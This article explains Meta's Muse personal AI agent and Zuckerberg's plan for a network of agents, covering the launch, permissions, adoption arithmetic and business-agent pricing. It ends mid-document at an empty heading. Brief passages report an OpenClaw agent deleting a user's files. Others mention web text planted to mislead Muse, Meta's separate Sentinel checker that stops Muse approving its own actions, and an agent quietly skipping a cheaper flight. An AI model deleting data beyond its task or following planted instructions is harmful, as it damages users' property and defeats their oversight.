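# Zuckerberg's plan for a large online network of Muse AI agents

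## What Muse is and what led to the plan

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, data and permissions. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, and people in North America and Europe can now use it. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said the company wants billions of these agents to form a network. Each person's Muse would deal with other people's Muses and with agents that sell or arrange things for businesses. Most of the network is still a plan.

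### What a personal agent does

A chatbot answers questions and leaves the person to act on the answers, while an agent does some of that work itself. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, uses email as an example. A chatbot can help word a message, but an agent can in theory receive a coworker's note, work out a reply and send it.

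Both use a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. An agent also has software that turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a web page or reading a calendar. The software sends the result of each action back to the model, which produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the person.

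Suppose someone asks Muse to book a table for four at a restaurant near the office on a free evening next week. If the person has connected a calendar, Muse checks it for free evenings. It then opens a browser, which the person can watch, searches for restaurants and fills in a booking form. If every restaurant is full, Muse can keep the task open after the person closes the app, look again later and write back when a table becomes available, whereas a chatbot would stop after reporting that there were no tables. If the restaurant requires a deposit, Muse has to ask before it pays. Meta set out these abilities at the launch in *Introducing Muse* (2026), which gives no figures for how often Muse completes such a task.

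In an interview on 25 September 2026, published in Chinese translation in 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse* ("Zuckerberg on Muse"), Zuckerberg explained how Muse keeps working between messages. The agent wakes at regular intervals, reviews what it has stored about the person's goals, and checks whether it can advance any of them. Meta's engineers call this its heartbeat. It is the main reason Muse can make suggestions that nobody asked for.

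He also used a restaurant booking to describe a skill that he thinks a personal agent needs and a programming agent does not. Muse may have a record that its user has an allergy or is pregnant. The user may not want the restaurant to learn this, so the agent should book the table while disclosing as little as it can. Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models for this discretion and that most companies building agents for programmers do not, but he offered no test results. The skill would matter much more in a network, where Muse may be dealing with the agent of a company that wants information about the user.

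### Who can use Muse, and what runs it

At first only people aged 18 or over in the United States could use Muse. It became available in Canada on 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*) and in the United Kingdom on 24 November (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). On 7 December, Meta announced that Muse was opening in the European Union (Meta, 2026, *Meet Muse*). Vegvari (2026) noted the same day, in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, that Meta had not yet confirmed the full list of EU countries, the local subscription prices, or whether the WhatsApp version works throughout the bloc.

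People can use Muse through its iPhone and Android app, the website muse.ai, or WhatsApp. It looks like a text conversation. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* described how users can give the agent a name and an avatar and change how it communicates. Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for people who use more computing power. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should cover what the vast majority of users need.

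The agent works on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, the Muse Secure VM, and has access only to the services that its user connects. These can include Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar and Spotify as well as Meta's own apps. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Muse has to ask before it sends an email or buys something, but it goes ahead with less risky tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse doesn't ask for approval every time because people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, so the check no longer protects them.

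Muse is the name of both the agent and a family of AI models. A model is the trained system that produces text and determines the next step. The agent is a product that connects a model to a browser, a memory, a schedule and the user's accounts, so Meta can switch to a newer model while the user keeps the same agent.

Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research group that Zuckerberg set up in 2025, released its first public model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open-source models, which had met a middling reception. In the September interview, Zuckerberg called the period after Llama 4 the most frightening moment, because he had believed the work was on track and it was not. He blamed his decision to have hundreds of people work in parallel,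 as Meta does for Instagram's recommendations, and said a language model needs a small group working closely together.

Meta then released newer versions quickly. Muse Spark 1.1 went into public preview in July, alongside new models for images and video. Fortune (2026) reported that the image tools angered many Instagram users because Meta let people use AI to edit other people's public photos without asking the owners' permission. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-source model that runs on a personal computer, and said it would give developers access to Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Wang told Axios that its improvements would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Six days later Meta launched the agent, which runs on Muse Spark.

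### From a home experiment to a forecast

Meta had the idea of an AI system for each person before it had the product. In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) becomes a tool for "personal empowerment" or a force for replacing large parts of society. He committed Meta to the first.

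Zuckerberg says this became a product because of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, when it had a different name. Users give it instructions through messaging apps. Many bought a Mac Mini, a small Apple desktop computer, so that the agent had its own machine to work on. Users also had to be willing to type commands and fix the agent when it broke.

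Early in 2026 Zuckerberg put together a version at home. He recalled in the 龙 interview that he and two colleagues, whom he called Nat and Alex, found the experience magical and concluded that billions of people would want it if it worked without the Mac Mini and the commands. Muse keeps OpenClaw's messaging style but replaces the Mac Mini with a virtual computer in Meta's cloud. The launch's success may have influenced Zuckerberg's account, which he gave two weeks afterwards, when Muse by his count already had millions of users, but the similarity between the two products supports it.

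Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Her account spread widely online. When Muse launched, Axios cited the incident as an example of what can go wrong when an agent has access to someone's things.

During Meta's quarterly earnings call on 29 July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that in five years billions of people would have a personal agent working towards their goals around the clock. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that they would not, as PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* reported. He was predicting the use of personal agents in general, and Meta had yet to release one. But in the transcript that Meta (2026) published, he also called the agents it was developing the foundation of its next products and sources of income.

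On that call, Zuckerberg also said that WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging services will become more important as people come to interact with "multiple agents", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Billions of People Will Have Personal AI Agents in Next 5 Years*. The remark points towards October, though he was still describing people who talk to agents, not yet agents that deal with one another while their owners do something else.

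### The August essay

Twelve days later, on 10 August, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg of about 6,500 words. In it, he first promises everyone a capable personal agent that works on any device and has a private mode that even Meta cannot look into. He gives examples from his home life, where his agent tracks his sleep and watches him train. Each weekend it plans a recipe for him and his daughter to bake, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake.

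Most of the essay is an argument about power, which could also serve as the reasoning behind a network of agents. Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what is good, no single superintelligent system could serve everybody, since it would have to put some people's values above others'. In his view, society stays in order because people and institutions with competing interests hold each other in check. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is now, because today the two sides often differ in money and skill.

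From this he concludes that as many people and businesses as possible should have their own agents. Each would serve its owner's goals, and the agents would "check and compete with each other" much as people do in an economy. This is the closest the August essay comes to the October plan. In the essay, competition keeps any one agent from dominating, but in October Zuckerberg shifted his emphasis to agents that work together. The essay doesn't describe a common network, rules for how one agent should approach another, or how agents would trade.

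The argument depends on each agent serving its owner. Zuckerberg accepts this and makes it his definition of alignment, the term AI researchers use for getting a system to act on the goals it is supposed to have. He argues that people will not trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, alignment must have been solved. But an agent could become very popular despite faults that are hard to notice. For example, people will find it much harder to notice that an agent passed over a cheaper flight than that it booked the wrong one.

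In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reported that Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with him about the value of open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed. Zuckerberg goes a small way towards answering this objection in his essay, where he writes that the balance would be stronger if several leading AI companies had models with different values. But a network of billions of Muse agents would make that balance depend mostly on Meta.

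### From the launch to October

The product Meta launched on 8 September was narrower than the one described in the essay. Zuckerberg had written that people who wanted more computing power would buy it through a continuous auction, which would keep the price as low as possible, but Meta began with the two flat monthly subscriptions. The fully private mode was not ready either, and Meta promised it for later in the year.

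Meta also offered no way for one person's Muse to deal with another's. The launch notice describes an agent that uses websites, forms and email, much as its owner would. It lists as a safety feature that each Muse runs on a computer no one else's agent can reach. This separation protects data and need not prevent agents from exchanging messages, but a messaging system would have to be built on top of it.

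Meta introduced the other pieces within five weeks. At Connect, its annual conference in late September, it presented Muse as the assistant for its smart glasses. Near the end of the month it released products for businesses, which would form the other side of any such network. Zuckerberg had said in the 25 September interview that a new generation of models was close but would not appear at Connect. On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full. It described them as its most capable models so far and claimed state-of-the-art results on the kind of tasks that agents carry out.

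## Zuckerberg's case for a network of agents

Zuckerberg announced the network in a few sentences on Meta's third-quarter earnings call on 21 October 2026. He said Meta expected Muse to serve billions of people and called this "both our mission and our strategy". The mission is to put a capable agent in everyone's hands, and the strategy is to have the agents work together, because he believes "billions of Muses in a network at scale" would accomplish more for their owners and for companies. He wanted "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible". Yildirim (2026) quoted the passage in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* and added that it was unclear what the collaboration would involve.

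### The October remarks

In Meta's transcript of its *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. He said this was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had started. The earliest users also seemed more likely to keep using their agent the longer they had it.

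These are good figures for a new product, but they are not evidence for a network, because the users had signed up for an agent that works alone. The remark about retention is also weaker than it sounds. People who dislike a product tend to leave early, so those who remain after six weeks mostly like it.

Zuckerberg then said that Meta had a product people wanted and was moving into a new phase. His three aims for this phase were more users, more revenue and a lower cost of computing, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) ("Muse ignites a new AI growth story"), which carries an abridged Chinese translation of the speech. Meta keeps Muse free for most people to attract more users. It plans to earn money mainly by charging businesses when Muse brings about a sale. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Zuckerberg expects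 more revenue per user from the agent than from Meta's apps. He also expects Muse's use of computing to become more than ten times as efficient within a year.

The aims conflict at first because every free user costs Meta money from the first day. Going from 10 million people to one billion is a hundredfold increase, so even with a tenfold gain in efficiency, Meta would still need ten times the computing power if each person used Muse as much as people do now. The cost of running Muse therefore limits how quickly any network can grow. Zuckerberg told investors that profits from Meta's main business would pay for the expansion in the meantime, and that Meta was the company best placed to carry out the strategy. But he said it was hard to predict how fast the Muse network would grow.

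He published much the same remarks on Facebook. Europa Press' *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) presented the network as a new goal, but the idea was already at least six weeks old. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, an interview that the journalist Alex Heath recorded a few days before the launch, touches on what happens when Muse agents start interacting. Later in September, as 龙 reported, Zuckerberg described people and several agents sharing a group chat or a work meeting in 2030, where an agent might appear as a hologram.

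*Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), published nine days before the earnings call, is a long conversation between Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison has a business interest in Muse, since Stripe handles purchases made through it. He asked Zuckerberg and Wang for their favourite uses of Muse. Wang's looks for obscure teas and buys one every week, often from a farm in Taiwan or Japan. Zuckerberg chose the mixed martial arts coaching he had mentioned in his August essay. Muse follows his training through cameras and advises him in the one-minute breaks between rounds.

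Neither example needs a second agent. The tea farm, for instance, only has to accept an order. To support Zuckerberg's argument, a network has to add something to what Wang's Muse already does by itself.

### The mission: agents for everyone

On the call, Zuckerberg repeated two claims from his August essay, that prosperity comes from giving individuals more power and that safety comes from a balance of power. The essay, which Meta published, extends the example of the superintelligent lawyer to cybersecurity. He argues that if everyone had a superintelligent system for security, it would help repair every weakness and make computer systems safer than they are today.

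Zuckerberg also argues that Meta would shift power towards individuals. He believes most other AI laboratories make systems for companies and governments, so their success would shift power towards large institutions.

The argument is strongest where one side already has help from AI. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide what to offer each customer and how to answer complaints. A customer reading a forty-page policy alone is at a disadvantage, but a capable agent could read the policy, compare it with three others and reply as fast as the insurer does. If companies will use agents anyway, giving customers their own is a plausible way to keep dealings fair.

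Zuckerberg does not apply the principle evenly, though. He writes in the essay that the defenders who restrain bad actors from misusing AI must always have more power and resources, and in some cases more advanced models. This deliberate imbalance requires someone to decide who counts as a defender.

Even if the whole argument is right, it supports giving people agents but not connecting them. Everyone could have a superintelligent lawyer or security expert that never exchanged a message with another Muse, so the case for a network has to rest on the strategy.

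### The strategy: more done together

Zuckerberg stated the strategy in one sentence, without the steps of the argument. A full version would start with the fact that an agent working alone soon has to wait for a person. Muse can quickly find its owner's free evenings, but to arrange a dinner it has to message three friends and wait for them to reply. If each friend had an agent with access to their calendar, the four agents could compare dates and send everyone one proposal to approve.

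Each new agent would then make the existing ones slightly more useful, which would attract more users. Economists call this a network effect, and the usual example is the telephone, which becomes more useful as more people own one. A company that started two years later would be offering an agent with few others to deal with, even if the agent was just as good. This is the reason to hurry, and to give the product away while the network is small. Sources reported that Muse launched with a free allowance of up to 100 million tokens a week (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). Start-ups in the same market, such as Instinct and Town, have no older business to pay for such an allowance.

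Meta also has an unusually good starting point. Zuckerberg said that 3.64 billion people use its apps each day. Meta recently built another large network, Threads, by starting with people who used its other services, and Zuckerberg said Threads now has more monthly users than its rival X.

The simplest measure of a network, the number of possible pairs of agents, overstates its value because hardly any of those pairs will ever have something to arrange. Someone in Ohio, for example, gains nothing when a stranger in Manchester sets up Muse. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 million agents make about 50 trillion pairs and one billion make about 500 quadrillion, which is ten thousand times as many pairs for a hundred times as many users.

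A better measure is how many of the people someone makes plans with have an agent. For example, someone might make plans with 50 people. The United States and Canada have about 380 million inhabitants, so 10 million agents would cover roughly 2.6% of them, and on average one or two of those 50 people would have a Muse. At 10% the average would be five, and at 70% it would be 35. It can't exceed 50, no matter how many other people join.

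### Four friends planning a dinner

Many plans involve more than two people, and the benefit arrives later for those. A group of four can leave the planning entirely to agents only if all four have one. If each person independently has an agent with probability p, the probability that all four have one is p⁴.

| Share of people with an agent | Both of two people have one | All of four people have one |
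|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (US and Canada, October 2026) | 0.07% | 0.00005% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

At 10% adoption, one group of four in ten thousand could plan this way. At 70%, about one in four could, so a sevenfold increase in agents would make groups in which everyone has one 2,401 times as common. By this calculation, Zuckerberg has good reason to want scale, because a network of moderate size would do almost nothing for groups. But the outlook for the next few years is discouraging. Even if all 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day had a Muse, they would make up about 44% of the world's population, and four people picked at random would all have one less than 4% of the time.

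People don't pick three friends at random to have dinner with, however. Friends tend to be similar in age and income, live in the same country and use the same messaging app. They also copy one another, and someone whose three friends arrange everything through Muse has a strong reason to get it too. Meta's rules add to the clustering, since it opened Muse to adults only and to one group of countries at a time.

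Clustering makes it much more likely that all four friends in a group have an agent. Suppose overall adoption is again 10%, but 70% of people have an agent in one tenth of friendship groups and only 3.3% do in the rest. All four friends then have an agent in 2.4% of groups (0.1 × 0.7⁴, plus a negligible amount from the other groups), which is 240 times the figure for independent choices. For someone who already has an agent, the chance that the other three friends do too also rises 240-fold, from 0.1% to 24%.

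A network could become useful to some circles of friends long before it reached billions of people. A university year group or a large family in which nearly everyone had a Muse would get most of the benefit even if no one else joined. This helps Meta, which can grow one circle at a time, much as Facebook did when it opened to one university after another. It also weakens the argument for worldwide scale, because a rival could win over circles in the same way.

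The p⁴ rule is also too strict in assuming that every friend needs an agent, since Muse can send an ordinary message to anyone without one. At 70% adoption, someone organising a dinner for four would wait for about one human reply instead of three, because on average 2.1 of the other three guests would have agents. The only gain from connecting two agents is getting a reply sooner, which may mean a few hours for a dinner next week. The gain would be larger for plans that keep changing, such as lifts to school among six families.

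### Links with businesses

The odds are better when a person's agent deals with a business. If q is the share of businesses whose agents accept requests from personal agents, someone who wants a haircut has a chance q of arranging it from agent to agent, whether or not any of their friends has a Muse. The chance falls only when a task needs several businesses at once. For a trip with a flight, a hotel and a hired car, it is q³, which is 34% when q is 70%.

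Muse can also fall back on using a business's website as a person would. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that his Muse writes its own video-processing software for the training sessions without his seeing any code. An agent that skilled can often deal with a business that has made no preparations for it, so a network adds less as Muse gets better at working alone.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents to eventually deal directly with businesses' agents. On the October call, she said the market would move away from agents trying to "navigate every digital experience like a human" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Her expectation is reasonable because web pages are designed for people, and an agent has to load each page, work out what the buttons do and start again when the layout changes. A business's agent could just send the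 price and available appointments.

Businesses need customers who have agents, but they don't need everyone in a particular group to have one. At October's level of adoption, a shop that serves 1,000 people a week would serve about 26 who have a Muse, and at 10% adoption it would serve 100. The shop's benefit rises in proportion to p, while the benefit to a group of four rises with p⁴. Each side still has a reason to wait for the other, because people want an agent that many businesses accept, and businesses want to see many agents before they spend money on them. Meta can reduce this problem by signing up a few very large retailers, which would raise the share of purchases covered much faster than the share of businesses covered.

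For these reasons, the commercial half of the network is likely to work first. The way people use Muse also suggests this. Zuckerberg said that shopping is the most common use and that more than a quarter of users shop with it.

His wording doesn't clearly separate links between people's agents from links between customers' and businesses' agents. "Billions of Muses" working together suggests mainly the first kind, although a shopkeeper can have a Muse too. Li's remarks were about the second kind, and Osmonbekov described the whole vision in those terms. The difference affects what "working together" can mean. Four friends choosing a date want nearly the same thing. A buyer and a seller both want a sale, but they want different prices, so their agents have to bargain as well as cooperate, and bargaining faster saves both sides time but doesn't make the deal fairer.

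### Who gains if the network is open

Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners to draft the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for how personal agents and businesses deal with each other. An open standard makes a network more useful but takes away much of its owner's advantage.

Suppose 40% of people have a Muse, 30% have a rival company's agent and nobody has both. If each kind of agent can deal only with its own kind, the chance that a Muse owner's three friends all have a compatible agent is 0.4³, or 6.4%. For the rival's customer, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Someone choosing between two equally good agents would pick Muse, so its lead would grow. If all the agents can deal with one another, the chance is 0.7³, or 34%, for both owners. Both groups are much better off, and the network no longer gives anyone a reason to prefer Muse.

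Email became more valuable as more people used it, but no single provider kept that value, because a message can go from any provider to any other. Most WhatsApp users, by contrast, have to be on WhatsApp to reach the people there. An open standard for businesses works like email, because a shop that adopts it to serve Muse has also done most of the work of serving Muse's competitors.

Zuckerberg's two arguments therefore favour different networks. The mission, which includes a balance among many independent agents, fits an open network where people can choose any company's agent and still reach everybody. The strategy gives Meta a reason to spend heavily and move fast, and this reason is much stronger if the network is closed. In an open network, Meta would have to keep its users through the quality of Muse, what Muse remembers about them, and its place in WhatsApp and Instagram. Those advantages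 may be enough, but Meta would have most of them without any network.

### What Zuckerberg left open

Zuckerberg gave no date for the network in his prepared remarks on 21 October. The closest he came to a timetable was saying that Meta is building, over the next few years, the computing capacity to serve more than a billion people. He also did not name a first step, such as a trial in which two friends' agents arrange a meeting, or a figure investors could use to judge whether the network was working. The number of Muse users is not a suitable measure, because it can rise while every agent still works alone.

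Zuckerberg did not explain how two people's agents would find each other, or how each would check that the other acts for the person it names. Agents can arrange a dinner using only a shared calendar, but they still need a rule about what they may reveal. An agent that rejects every Thursday evening may reveal its owner's weekly medical appointment. Someone also has to decide when an agent's "yes" commits its owner. If four owners each have to approve every message between their agents, as they now approve emails and purchases, they lose most of the time the agents save.

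Zuckerberg also left open whether other companies' agents may join. The draft standard covers dealings with businesses, so even if every personal agent can use it to shop, Meta could still reserve the links between people for Muse.

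## What the agents would do for people and for businesses

Users can already ask Muse to do most of the tasks Meta describes, and businesses can already use an AI agent to answer customers, but the two kinds of agent work separately. In the table, "working now" means Meta offers the function today, even if the agent sometimes fails at it. "Announced" means Meta has said it will add the function, and "hoped for" means its executives have described it as an aim.

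| Function | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopping, booking travel, filling in forms | Working now, through websites and some linked accounts |
| Sorting email, keeping a calendar | Working now, once the user connects them |
| Lowering bills, negotiating | Working now, by Meta's account |
| Long-term goals | Working now, as plans and suggestions |
| Arranging things with another person's agent | Hoped for |
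| Answering customers, recommending products, booking appointments | Working now in Meta Business Agent |
| Completing payments in a customer chat | Hoped for in June 2026 |
| Market research and reports on competitors for a business | Announced |
| Drafting adverts and reviewing accounts for a small firm | Working now, first in the United States and Canada |
| A business's agent dealing with a customer's agent | Hoped for |

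### What people use Muse for

Shopping is the most common use, and Muse can help without making the purchase. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had the agent search eBay twice a day for old electronics. The first list was poor, with worn items and others that didn't quite match. After Radochia told Muse to show only new listings in excellent condition at a fixed price, the lists were good enough to replace about 30 minutes of searching each evening. But Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI system make purchases.

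Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, Sataua reported three days after the launch in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026). Yet by 22 September Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News that he expects more people to hand over tedious jobs such as comparing deals across sites. People can use Muse for such jobs without trusting it to buy things, because a bad search result wastes a few seconds rather than money.

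Travel works less smoothly. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) recounts that the BBC's technology editor used Muse for a week before the British launch and found it "helpful but awkward". Muse found train tickets but could not book them through the cheaper app the editor normally uses, so it told the editor to do it. This is probably because Muse works in a browser on its own computer in the cloud and cannot operate an app on a user's phone.

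Muse's results with email and calendars depend on whether it is reading or writing. Radochia connected a Gmail inbox full of publicity messages, and Muse found an important one that Radochia had missed. It then kept track of which messages still needed a reply. The BBC's editor also let Muse write replies, and found some of them embarrassing. Each of these is one person's experience over one week, but they fit a sensible rule for new users, which is to let the agent read before letting it send.

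Muse's help with bills and negotiation is harder to judge. Meta wrote at the launch that Muse can negotiate for its owner, for example to lower a bill or sell a car for more. Lowering an energy bill can mean searching for a cheaper supplier or negotiating a lower price with the current one. The launch text gives no figures for either. The owner can't easily check the result, because someone who sells a car for $9,000 through Muse doesn't know what the same buyer would have paid without it. Some of the work may not be automated. *Meta Muse* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, cited a Reuters report that people were making some of Muse's phone calls.

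For long-term goals, Muse draws up a plan, finds time for it in the calendar and adjusts it as circumstances change. It also uses things the owner has mentioned or saved. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse can suggest a menu, turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. It can account for a guest's nut allergy only if the host has mentioned it. In the planned network, Muse could get that information from the guest's agent.

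### Buying a $200 coat

Suppose someone in the United States asks Muse for a waterproof winter coat, size medium, for about $200 including delivery, to arrive within ten days. Muse may have stored from an earlier conversation that the person dislikes wool. It opens the browser on its virtual computer and checks online shops for the price, the sizes in stock and the delivery date. Meanwhile, the person can take control of the browser or stop the task.

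Muse finds three coats, and the person chooses one that costs $189 plus $11 for delivery. Muse puts it in the shop's basket, fills in the address and stops. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected an account at the shop and saved a payment method. This pause is a good time to check the size, seller and delivery date, because mistakes can still be fixed by editing the basket. A wrong size usually won't show up in the total, since a large usually costs the same as a medium.

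After the person approves, a separate service makes the payment. If the person uses Link, Stripe's digital wallet, it creates a card number that works only for that purchase, so neither the shop nor Muse receives the real one. Link also covers eligible purchases for loss and damage, and offers free returns. At shops that support Shop Pay, the checkout service of the e-commerce company Shopify, the person can instead use the card and address saved with that service. Muse now supports Shop Pay, which Meta had only promised at the launch in September.

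The person has written one sentence and spent perhaps two minutes choosing and checking. The shop has only run its website, and nobody has bargained over the $189. If the shop had an agent that could talk to Muse, a few messages about price and stock could replace the page-by-page search.

### How permissions work

Meta lets users limit a permission by task, service, transaction or period of time, Axios reported at the launch. For the coat, a person could let Muse search their email only for last year's receipt, to find the right size. They could connect a calendar but not email, or approve a single payment of $200 to one shop. They could also give Muse access to the inbox only until Sunday, which is useful because people forget what they have allowed.

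A separate program called Sentinel enforces these limits. It runs on the same virtual computer as Muse and checks everything before it leaves that computer. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel first looks for an existing permission that covers the action. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise Sentinel blocks the action or asks the user. Meta keeps the two programs apart so that Muse cannot approve its own requests. This matters because Muse reads web pages written by strangers, some of which may contain text meant to mislead it.

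If Muse asked for approval at every step, most people would stop reading the requests. Suppose buying the coat takes 40 small steps, such as opening a page or choosing a size, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. Approving every step would take almost seven minutes. If one step in a thousand is wrong, the person would meet one bad request in every 25 purchases on average, after hundreds of harmless ones. Most people would have stopped reading long before then and would approve the bad request too. A single request before payment would take only ten seconds to read, and people would have a good reason to read it.

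For this reason, Meta lets Muse carry out low-risk tasks without asking. But when the BBC's editor used Muse, it asked for approval for each action. KBY Technologies reported that the editor found this comforting but also tiresome. The editor could reduce the requests by giving Muse more freedom in its settings. Annoyance can therefore weaken the safeguard in a second way, when users stop the requests altogether. Britain's data protection and competition regulators advise people to start with the most limited mode. That is good advice for the first week, but that mode also produces the most requests.

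The rule requires approval for every purchase, whatever its size. Someone who buys an $8 packet of tea every week has to approve it each time, just as they would an $800 flight. A weekly allowance for small purchases would remove many of these requests at little risk. A network would probably need something like it, because an agent that can't commit its owner to anything can't make a deal with another agent.

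### Meta Business Agent

Meta Business Agent, which Meta expanded worldwide in early June 2026, answers the messages that customers send to a business. According to Meta's launch text, *Conversations 2026* (2026), the agent can answer questions about the business, recommend products from its catalogue, book appointments, sort enquiries by how promising they are, and close sales. It replies at any hour in the customer's language, and the business decides when an employee should take over.

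The phrase "closes sales" may overstate what the agent could do at the time. In The Star's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026), Naomi Gleit, who leads Meta's expansion into business agents, described payment as an aim, saying "We actually want it to be able to complete the payment". She also named bookings and orders as aims. In an example Meta published in September, the agent answers a shopper's questions about whether an item comes in a small and whether it comes in white. When the shopper wants to pay but has an expired card, the agent passes the chat to an employee.

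More than one million businesses were using the agent on WhatsApp and Messenger by June, a large number for a new product. But Meta says it already deals with "hundreds of millions" of businesses, according to Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent*. Fewer than 1% of them were therefore using the agent, and those that were had adopted it while it was free.

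Meta began charging on 1 August, at a single worldwide rate of $2 per million tokens (Meta, 2026). A typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens and so costs 4 to 5 cents, including delivery. The reply itself may contain only a hundred tokens. The rest is mostly material the model processes first, such as the firm's instructions, its catalogue and the earlier messages. Meta estimates that a simple enquiry about opening hours takes four replies and costs 16 to 20 cents, while guiding someone through assembling a product takes ten and costs 40 to 50 cents.

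How affordable this is depends on what the business sells. If it takes ten replies to sell a $200 coat, they cost at most 0.25% of the price. If it takes four to sell a $4 loaf, they cost 4% to 5%. When only one conversation in ten ends in a sale, the cost per sale is ten times higher, which is too much for a bakery but still affordable for a clothes shop. A bakery with 50 four-reply conversations a day would pay $240 to $300 a month.

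Businesses can use another company's AI on WhatsApp, but since 1 October they have also had to pay Meta to deliver its replies, along with replies typed by staff. In Meta's comparison of total costs for a business in Brazil, a simple rival system came to 2 or 3 cents a message, an advanced one came to 9 or 10 cents, and Meta's own agent fell in between. The competitors' prices are Meta's estimates, but the comparison shows that its agent isn't the cheapest choice for a firm that only needs to give its opening hours.

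The prices make sense when the customers are people, who rarely question more than a few shops. A personal agent could ask 30 shops four questions each within minutes. At the present rate, each shop would pay 16 to 20 cents, about $5 to $6 in total, and 29 of the 30 would sell nothing. If Meta connects the two kinds of agent, it will probably have to charge differently for such questions or limit how many a personal agent can ask.

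The agent also has to wait for the customer to make contact. It may reply for 24 hours after each message from the customer, and after that the business has to pay for a separate type of message to contact the customer again. In a network built on the same rules, a person's Muse would always have to start the conversation.

Meta Business Agent also does some work for the owner. For a limited group of businesses, it prepares a morning briefing on chats they missed overnight. In June, Meta announced that it would later add market research, information about competitors and help with the calendar.

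### Muse for Small Business

Muse for Small Business, which Meta released on 29 September, works for a firm's owner rather than its customers. It is the ordinary Muse agent with extra skills and connections. According to *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026), it connects to a firm's Facebook pages, Instagram statistics and Meta advertising account, and to outside services such as Shopify for sales and QuickBooks for bookkeeping.

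The benefit comes from combining these sources. The owner of an online candle shop might know that sales and advertising costs both rose in October, but not whether one rise caused the other. Muse can compare the two records, point out an unusual expense and draft the next campaign. *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses* (Revell, 2026) reported that it can also manage calendars. Muse still needs the owner's approval to publish, send or spend anything, so the time saved is the time needed to prepare a draft minus the time needed to check it.

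*Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) points out several limits. Muse does not run payroll, file taxes or close a firm's books at the end of the year. It also has no shared team licence, so each employee in a shop with four employees would typically need their own subscription. The business functions come at no extra charge with Muse's usual plans, including the free one.

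The day after the product's release, Hale (2026) asked in the headline of *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business* whether anyone would actually need it. The answer probably differs from firm to firm. A plumber who gets work by word of mouth and spends the day in other people's houses has few records for Muse to combine, and would gain more from an agent that answers customers' messages. Foroudian thought Muse best suited people who sell online, advertise often and do several jobs themselves. Many of them already pay for software that covers each job, so Muse has to connect those jobs to be worth using.

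Owners also have reason to be careful with the advice Meta's agent gives on advertising. The agent now helps small firms decide what is working in their adverts and what to run next. Its advice may be good, but Meta earns most of its income from adverts, so it has a financial interest in whether an owner advertises at all.

### Meta Enterprise Platform

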